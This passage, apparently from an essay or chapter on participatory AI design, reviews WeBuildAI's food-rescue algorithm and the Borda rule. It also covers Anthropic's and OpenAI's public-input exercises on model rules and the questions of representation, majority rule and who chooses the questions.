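The participants were donors, volunteers, employees of recipient organizations and the nonprofit's own staff. Each built a model of their own judgement by comparing pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation. A program then found the weights that best fit these choices and scored each recipient by a weighted sum, much as the feed with sliders scored posts. Participants could also set the weights by hand. They then looked at example decisions from both models and chose the model that better represented their beliefs.

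When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, the option in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points. Here is an invented vote with three models and three recipients:

| Model | Near, wealthier area | Middle distance | Far, poorer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
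| Food pantry | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The middle recipient wins, although two of the three models ranked a different recipient first. The staff member who makes the final decision sees each recommended option's Borda score and its average ranking in each stakeholder group. This breakdown would have shown the problem with version A of the email assistant.

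Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. Participants trusted the combined algorithm, considered it fair, and became more sympathetic to the organization's difficulties. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions.

The study also compared the algorithm with the human dispatchers on records of past donations, a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than the moral graph trial, because participants approved of the algorithm and a separate test found that its decisions were an improvement.

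The approval came from a small group, though. Of 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions, and the others left early because their schedules or jobs changed. People who take part in several sessions over a year to help design something may be inclined to like it. Lee and colleagues also found that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs it captures, so a person's confidence in their model doesn't prove that it matches what they believed beforehand.

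### What developers have done with public input

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, was an early attempt by a large developer to combine many people's views. A constitution here is a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge possible answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them through Pol.is, an online platform that identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution and tested it for ability and social bias. These tests did not measure whether the voters recognized their views in the model's answers.

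Klingefjord and colleagues object that broad support tends to favour vague statements, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", both from this exercise. A developer learns almost nothing from a vote for the second. They also ran two Pol.is exercises, each with 300 people, and participants in the moral graph trial gave better ratings than the Pol.is participants on every question about legitimacy that the paper compares. Some of that difference may come from the format, since a personal conversation about one's values is more engaging than voting on strangers' comments.

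OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, without reading the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choices, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

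The average agreement of 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had learned about people in general. Agreement could also have been much lower in some countries or religious groups, and OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research.

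The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned these gaps into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the changes affected the guidelines on political content. It lists tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two things participants wanted that OpenAI did not adopt.

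A developer can have good reasons to overrule a panel. Participants judged each prompt on its own, and someone who sees no harm in one political message tailored to a reader may not be considering the effect of millions of such messages. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the participants' criteria into scoring guides for 986 prompts. It later asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank new answers to 140 of those prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

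The scoring guides predict participants' average ranking better than they predict any one person's choice. Averaging removes careless answers, which explains part of the difference, but it also removes real disagreement. The study tests whether the guides capture people's preferences, but doesn't establish whether participants thought the changes to the Model Spec reflected their views. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

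### Who takes part

Critics of these exercises often begin with who takes part. Most of the participants in *WeBuildAI* were white volunteers. Lee and colleagues reply that this reflects the makeup of volunteers and nonprofit staff in Pittsburgh, and that elections and public forums also rely on people who choose to take part. They add that they planned to recruit more people from minorities. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the US. OpenAI has also reported that research teams it funded struggled to recruit people with poor access to digital technology.

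Even a panel that matches the population might include only a few thesis students, so for most agents it seems better to recruit enough people from each affected group and report the groups separately.

The people who eat the donated food did not take part in *WeBuildAI*. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, that the nonprofit didn't have their contact details, for privacy reasons, and that employees of the recipient organizations could speak for them. But the recipient organizations could have passed on an invitation without sharing contact details. Employees also can't fully stand in for the people who eat the food, for the same reason that Emma's relative can't answer for Emma. An employee might care about convenient delivery times, while a client might care more about getting food their children will eat.

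### Majorities and minorities

Any method that adds up votes can let a large group overrule a small one. If the teachers and students vote between versions A and B, A wins by 60 to 40, no matter how much it harms the students.

The Borda rule favours compromises when there are several options, but its results depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds version C, which everyone ranks just below B. Teachers now rank A, B, C and students rank B, C, A. A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer who chooses the candidate versions could therefore change the winner without intending to. This is less of a risk in food rescue, where the options are real organizations.

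Klingefjord and colleagues instead look for a value that both sides consider wiser than their own. About 4% of the time, the votes produce no such value, and the graph makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the model. The developer's earlier training therefore decides the most divisive cases. For lasting conflicts, they suggest voting or separate models for different people.

OpenAI also suggests it might offer several defaults for people with different values. This could work for private conversations, but it does not help when one person's agent affects someone else, because the student can't choose the settings of the teacher's AI assistant.

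The scoring guides in *CoVal* come in two forms that treat minorities differently. In the full version, a criterion counts for

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

One person who gives a criterion 10 points therefore has as much influence as 16 people who give theirs an average of 5, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This protects unusual views, but it also protects some careless ones. The short version keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither criterion appears in the short version. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants, and they published the full version so that others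 can examine the disagreements.

### Who writes the questions

A developer that selects the prompts also decides which of its choices the public can comment on. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback, and says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. Participants could write their own criteria, but other participants never saw or rated them, so nobody could tell whether many people shared a concern the developer had missed.

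Lee and colleagues chose the factors for their models from those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. They left out the type and address of each recipient organization, because these might hint at its clients' race, gender or age and bias people's answers. That seems reasonable, but the researchers made the decision, not the stakeholders. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* for going further and directing technology towards problems that affected communities identify themselves.

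A developer could partly do this while keeping control of its rules. In a session of 20 prompts, it could reserve five for cases that earlier participants had submitted, and have everyone rate them. Students would probably submit replies that no teacher had thought to question. The developer should also publish the proposals it rejects, with its reasons, because otherwise people can't tell whether it ignored or disagreed with them.

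*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if they are consulted repeatedly without tangible outcomes. A short follow-up could reduce that risk and check whether the change helped. The developer would send each participant three pairs of unlabeled replies, each with one from before the change and one from after it, and ask which reply better fits what they had asked for. It should then report the answers by group. If teachers prefer the new replies and students prefer the old ones, the change has served the teachers but not the students.
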